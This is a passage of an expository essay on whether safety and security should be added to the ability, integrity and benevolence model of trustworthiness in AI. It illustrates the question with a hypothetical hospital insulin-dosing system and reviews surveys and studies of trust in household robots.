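# Safety and security as dimensions of trustworthiness in AI systems

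## Trust, trustworthiness and the three dimensions

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a person, an organisation or a machine deserve trust. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) reduced those qualities to three for people who work together: ability, integrity and benevolence. The model became one of the most cited in research on trust, and later researchers applied it to automation, robots and AI systems.

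Engineers and regulators demand safety and security from machines that can hurt people, including AI systems. Safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm, including by accident, and security means that it withstands deliberate attack, misuse or takeover by a third party. Researchers disagree about how these properties relate to the three dimensions of trustworthiness. Some hold that ability, integrity and benevolence already cover them, while others add them as a further dimension. Others place them outside trustworthiness, as causes of trust or as part of the risk that a user weighs.

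Suppose that a hospital uses an AI system to recommend insulin doses. The case is hypothetical, but Singh and Mayer's *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* lists insulin pumps among the physical devices that can carry AI. The system reads a patient's blood glucose, weight, meals and other drugs from the electronic record and proposes a dose, and a nurse decides whether to give it. The margin for error is small, because too much insulin can drive blood sugar low enough to cause seizures, coma or death, and too little leaves it dangerously high. A nurse on a busy ward cannot recalculate every dose by hand.

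### Trust, risk-taking and perceived risk

Mayer and colleagues define trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another. The party that trusts is the trustor, here the nurse, and the party trusted is the trustee. The trustor is willing to be vulnerable because they expect the trustee to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the trustee. For AI, Singh and Mayer treat the software and the organisation that runs it together as the trustee, because the organisation's purposes shape what the software does.

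Everyday speech uses "trust" for a judgement, an attitude and an act. The 1995 model separates them. Perceived trustworthiness is the trustor's judgement of the trustee. Trust is the willingness that comes from this judgement and from the trustor's propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that varies from person to person. Risk-taking is the act, as when the nurse injects the dose the system recommends. Trust alone exposes nobody to risk, so a nurse can trust the system even on a day when it recommends no doses.

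The trustor compares their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and acts on that trust if it is greater than the risk. Mayer and colleagues define "perceived risk" narrowly, as the trustor's beliefs about likely gains and losses *apart from* anything to do with this particular trustee. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but trusts no one, since the weather is not a party one can make oneself vulnerable to. On the ward, the patient's frailty and the potency of insulin are part of perceived risk, while the chance that the system has miscalculated is part of its trustworthiness. A nurse whose trust in the system never changes may therefore accept its dose for a robust patient but check it for a frail one.

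Earlier research on perceived risk mixed what people know about the trustee with what they know about the situation. Mayer and colleagues narrowed the term to separate the two, but ordinary usage still mixes them. Someone who calls the dosing system "risky" may mean that insulin is dangerous or that the software is bad, and only the second meaning concerns trustworthiness.

The model also includes a feedback loop in which a good outcome raises the trustor's opinion of the trustee and a bad one lowers it. The outcome alone does not determine which dimension changes. After an overdose, the nurse may conclude that the system is inept or that its maker hid a known fault.

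### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Such conclusions can be wrong. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 1995 model by separating the trustee's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness the trustor perceives. The trustor judges from cues, such as an error the nurse has seen, a certificate or a colleague's remark. The accuracy of the judgement depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether the person notices them and reads them correctly. Two nurses can judge the same unchanged system differently because one relies on experience and the other on a certification label. People tend at first to overrate automated systems for certain tasks, but they tend to underrate an algorithm after watching it fail.

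*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), following earlier work, calls trust "calibrated" when its level matches the system's trustworthiness. Calibration alone does not guarantee a good decision. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) describe a driver who will most likely arrive at work slightly early by the usual road. An outdated navigation system proposes local roads, which could make the driver either early or late. The driver may judge the device accurately and still follow it because they are needlessly pessimistic about the usual road. Wisniewski and colleagues define actual trustworthiness as the spread of outcomes with the AI's help and actual risk as the spread without it, and they compare the two to determine whether anyone should use the system. On the ward, the comparison would be with the doses that staff choose unaided.

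*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics, found no settled way to measure actual trustworthiness and bring perceptions into line with it. The review adds that providers are unlikely to build systems that reveal their own mediocrity. The distinction between perceived and actual trustworthiness also limits what evidence can prove about safety and security. A questionnaire may show that nurses judge a system's safety separately from its skill, but finding out whether the two really are separate requires testing the system.

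### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Ability is the skill to do a particular task. It is specific to a domain, so a system that doses insulin well may be useless with blood thinners, and any question about whether to trust a system has to specify the task.

Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A firm that puts profit above everything else may follow that principle faithfully and still lack integrity to its customers, if they find the principle unacceptable. This sense is unrelated to "data integrity" in computer security, which means that nobody has tampered with the data.

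Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trustor, beyond self-interest. Mayer and colleagues illustrate it with a mentor who helps a protégé without obligation or reward. Loan applicants and hospital patients rarely have such a bond with an organisation, let alone with its software, so Singh and Mayer widen the idea to care for the trustor *and people like the trustor*. In the insulin case, ability is getting the dose right. Integrity would include applying the hospital's agreed protocol to every patient and reporting errors honestly. If the maker had tuned the system to favour its own brand of insulin, the system would fall short on benevolence.

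Integrity and benevolence often go together, but Singh and Mayer use the example of a bank to show that they are distinct. If the bank's AI favours married applicants for mortgages, a married couple who think this discrimination is wrong will see the system as benevolent towards them but low in integrity. If the bank instead favours underrepresented groups, an applicant from outside those groups may approve of the principle and still expect to lose by it, and so see high integrity but low benevolence. Anyone who wants to add safety or security to the list of dimensions will have to produce similar examples, in which one quality is high while another is low.

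Mayer and colleagues made the same claim about all three qualities, which may be related but can each vary independently. In their example, an honest mentor may know too little to help. A mentor who is able and honest may have no attachment to the protégé, who would then hesitate to admit a mistake. A kind but inept mentor could significantly harm the protégé's career without meaning to, and the 1995 paper attributes this harm to a lack of ability.

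Mayer and colleagues deliberately kept the list short, folding into their three dimensions the conditions of trust that earlier authors had proposed, which numbered as many as ten. Of the ten in a 1991 inventory by John Butler, they placed competence under ability; loyalty, openness, receptivity and availability under benevolence; and consistency, discreetness, fairness, promise fulfilment and integrity itself under integrity. They reasoned that a trustor who found someone lacking in one of Butler's ten would also think less of that person on one of the three. This does not establish that the ten are parts of the three. If indiscretion lowers a person's perceived integrity, discreetness may be a part of integrity, or it may be an antecedent, something that raises perceived integrity without being part of it. Mayer and colleagues also did not call the list complete, writing that the three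 appear to explain "a major portion of trustworthiness".

### Safety and security

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line could corrupt the message, and so could an adversary, Eve. To detect errors caused by noise, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob computes again and compares. This doesn't work against Eve, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key known only to her and Bob.

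The insulin system has the same two weak points, since either a faulty meter or an intruder in the hospital network can give it a false glucose reading. Protecting it against one does not guarantee protection against the other. Lin and colleagues note that a medical AI may be secure against data breaches but unsafe because of built-in bias, and that a self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking. A failure in one dimension can also cause a failure in the other, as when an attacker breaches the car's security and crashes it.

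Increasing safety sometimes reduces security, and vice versa. A locked door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. If the door unlocks when the alarm sounds, people can escape, but a burglar can get in by setting off the alarm. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, use the locked door as their standard example of this conflict, which they call antagonism. Safety and security can also depend on each other, reinforce each other or have no bearing on each other. Kolb and colleagues compared fourteen methods for modelling the two together and found that none had its own constructs for these interactions, so methods for engineering the trade-off are less mature than the example suggests. They also give a hospital example, in which passwords protect patients' records but get in the way during emergencies. Similarly, requiring a login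 before anyone can override a dose makes the insulin system harder to sabotage but delays corrections.

A real but less clear-cut example comes from aviation, where airlines reinforced cockpit doors against hijackers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Conversation's *Germanwings flight 4U9525* recounts how, according to French investigators, a co-pilot used the locked door to keep the captain out and destroy the aircraft. The door meant to keep attackers out of the cockpit also prevented the captain from stopping one inside it. Because the co-pilot acted on purpose, the crash counts as a security failure by the test of intent, as well as a safety catastrophe.

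Sources differ on what "safety" covers. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under the term, and that some researchers treat resistance to attack as a branch of safety. A single new dimension might be enough under this broader definition, but under the narrower one safety and security are separate candidates, and one could qualify without the other.

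### What "dimension" can mean

Part of the dispute comes from the word "dimension", which has at least three uses in this literature.

In the 1995 model and in Singh and Mayer's work, trustworthiness is defined as consisting of ability, integrity and benevolence. Adding safety as a dimension in this sense implies that the definition was incomplete. The three dimensions are also antecedents of trust, because they help to bring it about and it is separate from them. Calling safety "an antecedent of trust" could therefore mean either that it is part of trustworthiness or that it is a separate influence on trust.

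Psychologists who work with questionnaires often use "dimension" to mean a factor, a group of items whose answers vary together, which they take as a sign of one underlying judgement. They find these groups using a statistical method called factor analysis. Mayer and colleagues also wrote about "factors of trustworthiness", but they identified theirs by reviewing earlier theories.

Assessors treat each dimension as an entry on a checklist. *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) surveys how to evaluate systems against institutions' requirements, such as fairness, privacy, robustness and transparency. The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* has five "evaluation dimensions". Different lists can use the same word for different things. "Integrity" is a moral quality in the 1995 model, but in *The FRIES Trust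 Score* it means the integrity of data and models. The score's last dimension, the safe use of confidential information, would fall under security for Lin and colleagues.

A quality can be a dimension in one of these senses and not in another. Encryption of patient records may belong on the hospital's checklist even if no nurse thinks about it. Nurses' answers about safety and skill may form a single factor because nurses at the bedside cannot tell the two apart, even if an engineer can.

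### Four tests for a new dimension

A quality should meet the four conditions that the original three parts of trustworthiness (ability, integrity and benevolence) are based on before it is added to them.

- It describes the trustee. The weather, the stakes and the trustor's temperament all affect what people do, and the 1995 model keeps them out of trustworthiness for that reason.
- It can vary while the others stay fixed. For safety, this calls for two dosing systems that are equally able, honest and well-meaning, one of which is more dangerous than the other.
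- People or assessors can tell it apart. Nurses might do so in their answers to a questionnaire, or engineers in measurements of the system.
- It improves prediction or decisions. A longer list has to earn its length by forecasting trust better or by showing a hospital something it would otherwise have missed.

There is some evidence that the original three dimensions, ability, benevolence and integrity, help explain why trust changes. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees for 14 months, during which their company introduced a performance appraisal system that staff found more acceptable. Trust in top management rose, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the link between employees' views of the appraisal system and their trust. The study does not rule out that a fourth dimension would have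 added to the explanation.

Researchers have extended the list before. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, describe Graham Dietz and Deanne Den Hartog's "ABI+" model, which adds predictability to ability, benevolence and integrity. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, report that in 2020 Breuer and colleagues combined earlier research with interviews and arrived at both predictability and transparency. Predictability here means behaving consistently, as distinct from being skilled, and transparency means sharing information clearly and openly.

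Predictability does well on the second test, because a dosing system can err by the same amount every time, or be right on average but erratic from day to day. It does less well on the fourth. In 1995, Mayer and colleagues judged predictability insufficient for trust, giving the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees trust such a boss less, because predictable behaviour raises trust only when it is welcome. Toreini and colleagues describe predictability as reinforcing perceptions of the other three qualities, so it seems more like confidence in a judgement already formed than a separate ground for trust.

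Researchers also disagree about which dimension reliability belongs to. In 1995, Mayer and colleagues put it under integrity, along with consistency. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See recast the three dimensions for automation as performance, process and purpose, and put reliability and predictability under performance, their counterpart of ability. Researchers classify transparency differently too. Mayer and colleagues assign openness towards people in general to integrity and openness towards the trustor to benevolence, while Breuer and colleagues treat transparency separately.

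## The view that ability, integrity and benevolence are enough

Researchers who consider ability, integrity and benevolence sufficient accept that an AI system must be safe and secure. They hold that its safety and security already depend on how well it does its task, which principles the people behind it keep and whose interests it serves. On this view, a fourth dimension for safety and security would count the same qualities twice.

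### Parsimony

A short list of dimensions is better than a long one only if it leaves out nothing important. Mayer and colleagues compared more than twenty earlier accounts of what leads to trust and found that ability, benevolence and integrity, or close synonyms, kept recurring. They also noted a parallel in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's credibility depends on the intelligence, character and goodwill that listeners perceive. But all these accounts concerned trust between people, so their agreement is weaker evidence about what makes a machine trustworthy when it can injure someone.

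In the 1995 paper, Mayer and colleagues also argued against splitting a dimension whenever there are two ways to fall short on it. They granted that inconsistent actions and bad principles are different reasons to doubt a person's integrity, but answered that trust depends on how much integrity the trustor perceives, whatever the reason. A defender of the three dimensions can treat safety the same way. A nurse may doubt the insulin system's ability because it miscalculates doses or because a faulty meter easily misleads it, and either doubt lowers the nurse's trust.

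Longer lists of dimensions have not brought agreement on what trustworthiness means. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness in 68 papers. It also cites a review of 200 AI ethics documents that grouped reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness as a single principle. That grouping cannot explain what trustworthiness consists of, because it includes trustworthiness itself.

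Several researchers have fitted what people say about AI into the original three dimensions. Bedué and Fritzsche (2021), in *Can we trust AI*, interviewed experts from various companies and sorted their requirements for trusting AI into subcategories of ability, integrity and benevolence. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a study of people who use a real computer-vision application, found the 1995 model "applicable and useful", but replaced its three definitions with Lee and See's versions for automation and called the model "by no means a comprehensive trust model". Both studies took the three dimensions as given, so neither tested whether adding a fourth would have fitted the interviews better.

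Some questionnaires also still use the model. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026), a study of an AI assistant that helps people understand Reddit posts, uses a questionnaire with four statements on ability, three on benevolence and three on integrity. None is about harm or attack, which is reasonable for such a low-stakes tool. But a nurse who rated an insulin system "highly capable" might be thinking of its average accuracy rather than its rare overdoses.

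### The organisation as part of the trustee

Singh and Mayer's chapter in *A Research Agenda for Trust*, edited by Mayer and Mayer (2024), is the most developed application of the three dimensions to AI. Munindar Singh is a computer scientist, and Roger Mayer is the first author of the 1995 model. They do not argue directly against a safety dimension, but the way they apply the three leaves less need for a fourth.

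Singh and Mayer consider ability, integrity and benevolence enough because they count the organisation as part of the trustee. Someone who views AI purely as a technical artefact can easily speak of its ability, but will struggle to find integrity or benevolence in it. They could instead take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, and explain a machine's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it, as when someone says that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold. This makes it natural to call software benevolent, but it hides the people whose choices shaped the software. Singh and Mayer therefore judge the whole "sociotechnical system", the combination of people, organisations and technology. They consider the 1995 model suitable for this because it was designed to apply to groups and organisations as well as individuals, and they describe such a system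 as "simply a technologically enhanced system of people".

This choice of trustee matters for safety and security because a dosing program's maker and the hospital can decide to hide a fault or put off a security update, which the program itself cannot do. If the trustee includes the maker and the hospital, their negligence counts against its trustworthiness, and no separate dimension is needed to record it.

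The wide definition can also make it unclear who is responsible. For physical devices, Singh and Mayer distinguish the builder, owner, operator and maintainer, because different organisations may fill these roles. An assessor who gave a single verdict on the insulin system could blame a careful software maker for a hospital's carelessness, so the assessor would have to examine each role.

### A scorecard for diagnosis

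Singh and Mayer combine ability, integrity and benevolence with four properties that the US National Science Foundation asked researchers to consider: fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The foundation deliberately left these terms undefined, so Singh and Mayer give working definitions. Fairness concerns how a system distributes good outcomes, for example among demographic groups, and ethics concerns whether it favours deserving people. Accountability means justifying decisions and correcting course, and transparency means making decisions clear.

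Singh and Mayer cross three dimensions with four properties to make a grid of twelve cells, and fill each cell with "critical questions". In the study of argument, where the term comes from, a critical question raises a concern that an argument must address to be complete. Their running example is an AI that helps a bank decide on mortgages. Under accountability, an assessor checks whether the AI assembles the data to justify its decisions to regulators (ability), tries to correct problems that come to light (benevolence) and gives truthful justifications (integrity). A bank that keeps excellent records but never corrects a bad decision would do well on ability and badly on benevolence.

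Singh and Mayer value the three dimensions for their "diagnostic utility", because they help explain why someone does or does not trust an AI. They contrast this approach with a 2020 analysis of 65 articles that defined trust as a kind of reliance. People sometimes rely on a system because they have no alternative, so reliance alone does not show why they took the risk. A nurse who follows every recommended dose may think highly of the insulin system or may have no time to check it.

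The same reasoning supports a strong argument against a safety dimension, although Singh and Mayer do not make it. A hospital that learns only that its insulin system is unsafe knows that the system can cause harm but not why, so it does not know what to repair. A low score on ability, benevolence or integrity would point to the source. If the system miscalculates, the maker has to correct the software. If the maker knows about overdoses in frail patients and does not care, the hospital needs another supplier or a contract that changes the maker's incentives. If the maker hides faults, the hospital needs access to the maker's incident records.

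However, a model with fewer dimensions gives less detail for diagnosis. The 1995 paper could treat integrity as a single dimension because its account of trust did not depend on the reasons for a low score, but someone who has to fix the problem needs to know those reasons. The grid is a compromise that keeps three dimensions and puts the detail in the columns.

Singh and Mayer suggest that assessors could add up the results by row or column to measure trustworthiness. They give no scale or weights, and a plain sum would be dangerous in medicine, since a high score for clear explanations could offset a low score for wrong doses. A sum also cannot represent the interactions that Singh and Mayer describe. Greater ability normally makes an AI more trustworthy, but it makes the AI less trustworthy to people who think it is working against them, such as those who expect to suffer from a system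 that catches rule-breakers.

### Wasabi and the gaps in lists

*Wasabi* (Singh and Singh, 2022) adapts the 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues to describe the qualities that the trustee actually has, rather than those the trustor perceives. In this version, ability means promoting the trustor's goals, benevolence the trustor's interests and integrity the trustor's values. Trustworthiness is always relative to a trustor, a context and a purpose.

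Singh and Singh criticise the practice of defining trustworthy AI by a list of desirable properties. IBM's list consists of explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. A similar list from the consultancy Deloitte adds accountability and "safe and secure". Singh and Singh used their own judgement to divide such properties among the three dimensions, and concluded that the lists heavily favour ability, with some integrity and too little benevolence. A company could therefore satisfy a whole list and still fall short on benevolence. For example, an insulin system could favour its maker's brand and still be robust, private, explainable, fair to different groups of patients and fully transparent about the favouritism.

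Some recent lists are narrower still. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, lists two core dimensions of trustworthiness: safety and robustness, and privacy and system security. It treats value alignment, fairness, transparency and accountability as complementary concerns. A system could do well on both core dimensions while faithfully serving the wrong party.

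The argument from gaps supports keeping benevolence and integrity, but it does not prove that the three dimensions cover everything on the lists. Singh and Singh say they do not want to replace such lists. They also quote "safe and secure" from Deloitte but omit it from the properties they divide among the three dimensions, which leaves the status of safety and security unsettled.

Singh and Singh take their evidence from American court cases. Judges and juries examine the facts of a real dispute at length, so Singh and Singh have more confidence in their verdicts than in surveys about hypothetical situations. In a 1972 case, another car hit Lilly Gray's Ford Pinto from behind, the fuel tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died, and her passenger survived with severe burns. The industry's practice after a failed safety test was to redesign and retest, but Ford sold the car knowing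 of the defect. Singh and Singh class the defect as a lack of ability, which led to compensatory damages, and Ford's apparent failure to disclose it as a lack of integrity, which led to punitive damages as well.

In another case, volunteers in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes safety standards for industrial products, manipulated a standard so that a product from their employer's competitor would not comply. Singh and Singh class the society's failure to control the volunteers as a lack of integrity. They apply benevolence to a case in which a Coast Guard helicopter crew tried to lift Loretta Lawter from the water. The crew did not secure her to the cable, as standard procedure required, and she fell to her death. The court found that the crew had taken on a duty of care by attempting the rescue.

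Some of these placements are debatable. The helicopter crew wanted to save Lawter, so their departure from procedure looks more like a lack of ability or integrity than of benevolence. A company that knows how to respond to a failed safety test and sells the car anyway does not obviously lack ability. Singh and Singh sorted the cases themselves and had no fourth category. Their cases show that the three dimensions can describe failures of safety, but someone who wanted a separate safety dimension could cite most of the same cases.

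### The reduction applied to the insulin system

Singh and Mayer have no columns for safety or security in their grid, although they expect that assessors could write similar questions for devices such as insulin pumps. Adding the two columns gives a reconstruction of how the three dimensions would absorb both properties:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Does the system avoid overdoses, even when a reading is missing or wrong? | Does it keep dosing correctly when someone tampers with its data? |
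| Benevolence | Do the maker and the hospital look for harm to patients and try to prevent it? | Do they protect patients from intruders even when a breach would cost them nothing? |
| Integrity | Do they follow the agreed safety rules and report faults? | Do they disclose breaches and install the updates they promised? |

Avoiding overdoses belongs under ability because a harmful dose is a way of doing the task badly. Singh and Singh support this classification, since they count designing a system to protect it against hazards as part of ability. These hazards include rare events that become dangerous in combination. For example, a late meal and a slightly wrong glucose reading might each be harmless, but together they could lead to an overdose.

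This step depends on how one describes the task. A system that occasionally recommends ten times too much could still predict the usual dose well on average, but it lacks ability if the task is to keep blood glucose in range without dangerous lows. A defender of the three dimensions needs this stricter description and has to choose it before anything goes wrong. Otherwise the defender could redefine "ability" after each accident to cover it, and the claim that ability includes safety would be true by definition.

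Caring whether the patient comes to harm belongs under benevolence. Singh and Singh hold that a trustworthy AI would learn about the trustor's circumstances and learn enough to tell whether the trustor's interests are at risk. With insulin, this could mean checking a patient's kidney function, because failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, and monitoring patients after a software update. Here the nurse decides whether to rely on the system, but the patient bears the harm. Singh and Singh's account still covers the patient because they count people a system happens to affect as trustors. In their example, a self-driving car owes a duty of care to a pedestrian crossing in front of it as well as to its passenger.

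On this view, following safety rules and reporting faults belong under integrity. Singh and Singh's discussion of the Ford Pinto supports this for hidden defects, and the manipulated engineering standard supports it for safety rules. Applying this to a hospital's dosing protocol is a reconstruction.

Fitting resistance to attack into this view takes more interpretation. Singh and Singh describe robustness as reliable performance despite adversaries, and they associate it mainly with ability. The 1995 model supports this with Mayer and colleagues' example of a mentor whose skills stay the same but who becomes less able to advance a protégé's career after top management changes. Ability therefore depends on the circumstances in which the trustee works, and an insulin system that doses well only while nobody tampers with its readings is less able on a network with intruders.

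The rest of the protection depends on the hospital, as operator, being diligent about installing updates and limiting who can log in. The hospital is part of the trustee as Singh and Mayer define it. They do not discuss this argument, and it is weaker for attacks in which an intruder takes over the system and decides what it does.

### Disagreement over where security belongs

The main difficulty is that researchers who use the three dimensions put safety and security in different places. For example, *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) proposes the MATCH model to explain how users come to trust an AI model. It groups the attributes that make a model trustworthy under ability, "intention benevolence" (what its makers built it for) and "process integrity" (whether it works in a way that suits the user's goal). Users judge these attributes from cues in the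 system's output, in information about how the model works and in the features they use to interact with it. Some users analyse the cues carefully, while others use rules of thumb, such as the belief that machines are more reliable than people.

Liao and Sundar illustrate MATCH with HealthChecker, an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. Unlike a doctor, a patient usually cannot check a suggestion against their own knowledge, so a cue that informs the doctor may lead the patient to trust the app too much. Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if the makers use it truthfully, it reflects a real attribute of the model and it leads users to judge that attribute accurately. The app's sleek design is not warranted because it has no bearing on the diagnoses. To guard against deception, they recommend cues that require effort or money from the makers, such as certification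 by an established review board.

MATCH divides security between ability and benevolence. Robustness against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, counts as ability. Being "security conscious" counts as benevolence, along with preserving privacy, because Liao and Sundar treat it as part of the makers' intentions.

Thiebes, Lins and Sunyaev (2020), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, chose integrity instead. They group safety, security and privacy under non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm to people. They link this principle to integrity because it requires an AI system to act honestly and consistently and to keep to ethical principles. Even Singh and Singh associate robustness mainly with ability but treat railway safety and security as a matter of benevolence towards the public when they discuss a railway that scanned a truck driver's biometrics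 without consent.

These differences weaken the argument from diagnosis. If one assessor records a hospital's poor password policy as a lack of ability and another records it as a lack of benevolence, their scores will lead to different fixes.

A defender can reply that one property may serve several dimensions. Singh and Mayer's grid works this way, since each of its four properties has questions under ability, benevolence and integrity. The conflicting placements of security then concern different things. Withstanding poisoned data is an ability of the model, being security conscious is an intention of its makers, and keeping to a rule against harm is a matter of principle. HealthChecker's makers could intend to protect the app and fail for lack of skill. Users would also learn about ability and intentions from different cues. Liao and Sundar suggest robustness metrics as evidence of ability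 and documentation as evidence of the makers' intentions.

Liao and Sundar add that a single feature can affect several grounds of trust. They suggest this may explain why transparency features often lead people to trust a model more even when they should not rely on it. People may think better of the makers' intentions or the model's process without thinking its answers are more accurate. But this point is about what users infer from a feature, so it only indirectly supports the idea that security itself has parts in all three dimensions.

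Dividing security among ability, benevolence and integrity also means that a single breach could lower all three scores, and an assessor who added them up would count it three times. The division may still leave something out. When Thiebes and colleagues matched five ethical principles to the qualities that people look for in a trustee, they found no direct match for autonomy, which includes human oversight of AI. Liao and Sundar adopt the three dimensions but invite other researchers to expand them.

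## The view that safety and security are a further dimension

People can think a machine is good at its job and still be afraid of it. A nurse may believe an insulin-dosing system gets almost every dose right and still worry that it will seriously harm a patient or leak the ward's records. Researchers who add a dimension for safety and security treat this worry as a separate judgement. They think a questionnaire that covers only ability, integrity and benevolence misses one reason people distrust AI.

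*Safety trust in intelligent domestic robots* (You, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues directly for adding this dimension. Its preprint, *Human-AI Security Trust in Smart Home Robots and Its Influencing Factors* (2025), describes how trust changed as robots did. People trusted early robots as tools, for doing their tasks reliably. Once robots could interact socially, trust also depended on whether they seemed to care about their users. Household robots now move around on their own, carry cameras and connect to the internet, so people also need to believe that a robot will not injure them or expose their private lives. You, Qi and colleagues call this "safety trust". They argue that a risk of injury or leaked data may lower people's trust in a robot even if their opinion of its performance and their view of it as a social partner stay the same.

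Part of the argument is that robot makers need large amounts of data to improve their algorithms, which gives them a motive to collect it without the user's knowledge. But a customer who suspects this doubts the company's benevolence or integrity, and Singh and Mayer would already count that doubt because they include the company in the trustee. Accidents are a better example for the new dimension because they require no bad motive. Its supporters would still have to show that people do not simply see an accident-prone robot as bad at its job.

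### A survey of 47 countries

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each country had at least 1,001 respondents, and with a few exceptions the samples matched the national population in age, gender and region. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, or AI that helps managers hire and promote staff.

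The survey used nine statements to measure perceived trustworthiness, which it divided into two components. "Technical ability" covered whether AI produces accurate, reliable output and provides a helpful service. "Safe and ethical use" covered whether AI is safe and secure to use, is fair, does no harm and upholds privacy rights. On average, 65% of respondents endorsed AI's technical ability and 52% its safe and ethical use.

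Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in all 47 countries trusted AI's technical ability more than its safety and security. In Finland, where people rate AI's trustworthiness very low, half of respondents thought AI systems provide a helpful service, but only a third thought they were safe and secure to use. In Egypt, where trustworthiness ratings are high, the figures were 83% and 72%.

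Gillespie and colleagues use this gap to explain why people use AI that they do not fully trust. Two thirds of respondents said they intentionally used AI at least every few months, but only 46% were willing to trust it. On this account, people use AI because they are confident in its ability, but are wary because they have doubts about its safety and its effects on people.

However, a gap between two averages does not show that people make two separate judgements. Pupils may get 65% of the easy questions in an arithmetic test right and 52% of the hard ones, although both sets measure arithmetic. Gillespie and colleagues compared the two ratings within each person and counted only differences above a minimum size, but this does not solve the problem, because each pupil would also do worse on the hard questions. To show that safety is a separate judgement, researchers need to find that opinions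 of safety vary independently of opinions of ability. The results from Egypt and Finland suggest instead that the two vary together. Egyptians rated AI far higher than Finns did on both components, and more Egyptians thought AI safe than Finns thought it helpful.

Another problem is that "safe and ethical use" combines safety and security with ethics. Someone who thinks a hiring system is well protected against hackers but unfair to women would give it a lower score on this component. Fairness belongs under integrity in the 1995 model, and the wish to do no harm is close to benevolence. A defender of the three dimensions could therefore read the 52% as doubt about integrity and benevolence, which the model already includes. Gillespie and colleagues describe the Finnish and Egyptian figures as agreement that AI is "safe and secure". But their chart of countries uses the whole component, so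 opinions about ethics probably affect those figures too.

One result of the survey fits the view poorly. Among people asked about healthcare AI, 57% were willing to share information with it and 48% were willing to rely on its output. Willingness to share was also higher for the other uses of AI. If people trusted AI's skill but feared for their data, they should have been more willing to rely on it than to share information with it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that patients routinely share information with healthcare providers. Reluctance to rely on a diagnosis may also come from fear that a wrong one will injure the patient. The result suggests that opinions about ability and safety do not translate simply into what people are willing to risk, though it does not refute the view.

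The survey also cannot show whether "safe and ethical use" predicts willingness to trust better than technical ability alone. Gillespie and colleagues built a statistical model of what predicts trust, but their measure of trust combined willingness to trust with perceived trustworthiness.

The model also included concern about the risks of AI as a separate predictor. With other predictors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in this concern was associated with a fall in trust of 0.08 standard deviations. The same increase in the predictor for institutions, which combined belief in existing safeguards with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, was associated with a rise of 0.62. Opinions about safety entered the model as part of trustworthiness, as concern about risks such as cyberattacks, and as the belief that current laws make AI safe to use, so the small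 figure for concern does not show that safety hardly matters to trust.

### Safety trust in household robots

You and colleagues tested whether safety forms a group of its own. They asked people to imagine humanoid robots that might soon enter homes as nannies or even family members, and to rate 50 statements about them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The preprint reports 1,293 usable responses. The participant table in the journal adds up to 1,493, which is probably a misprint, because the two halves of the sample contained 650 and 643 people.

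They used one half to find groups of statements whose answers varied together, and the other half to check the grouping. Removing statements that fitted badly left 19 in three groups, which they tested again on 433 new people. The table below paraphrases the 19 statements in You and colleagues. A loading measures how closely the answers to a statement follow the judgement its group is supposed to share, with 1 as a perfect match.

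| Group | What the statements are about | Loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trust (7) | Leaking information without permission; malfunctioning and causing an accident; selfish intentions; worse privacy leaks than from phones; knocking furniture onto someone; using a kitchen knife; injuring relatives in the robot's care | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Relational trust (6) | Friendship; relief from loneliness; confiding in a robot; a sense of security at home; acting in the user's best interest; honesty | 0.65 to 0.75 |
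| Performance trust (6) | Being more capable than humans in some respects; saving time; replacing human jobs; matching or surpassing most human abilities; making life easier; completing assigned tasks | 0.33 to 0.54 |

You and colleagues call these dimensions of trust. But most of the statements concern people's beliefs about robots, so in the terms of the 1995 model they measure perceived trustworthiness rather than the willingness to be vulnerable.

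The results give the view some support. A model with three groups fitted the answers clearly better than a model with two in the half of the sample used for checking. The two highest loadings in the safety group were for leaking information (0.87) and for malfunctioning and causing an accident (0.85). People who feared one therefore tended to fear the other, as they would if both fears came from a single judgement about safety.

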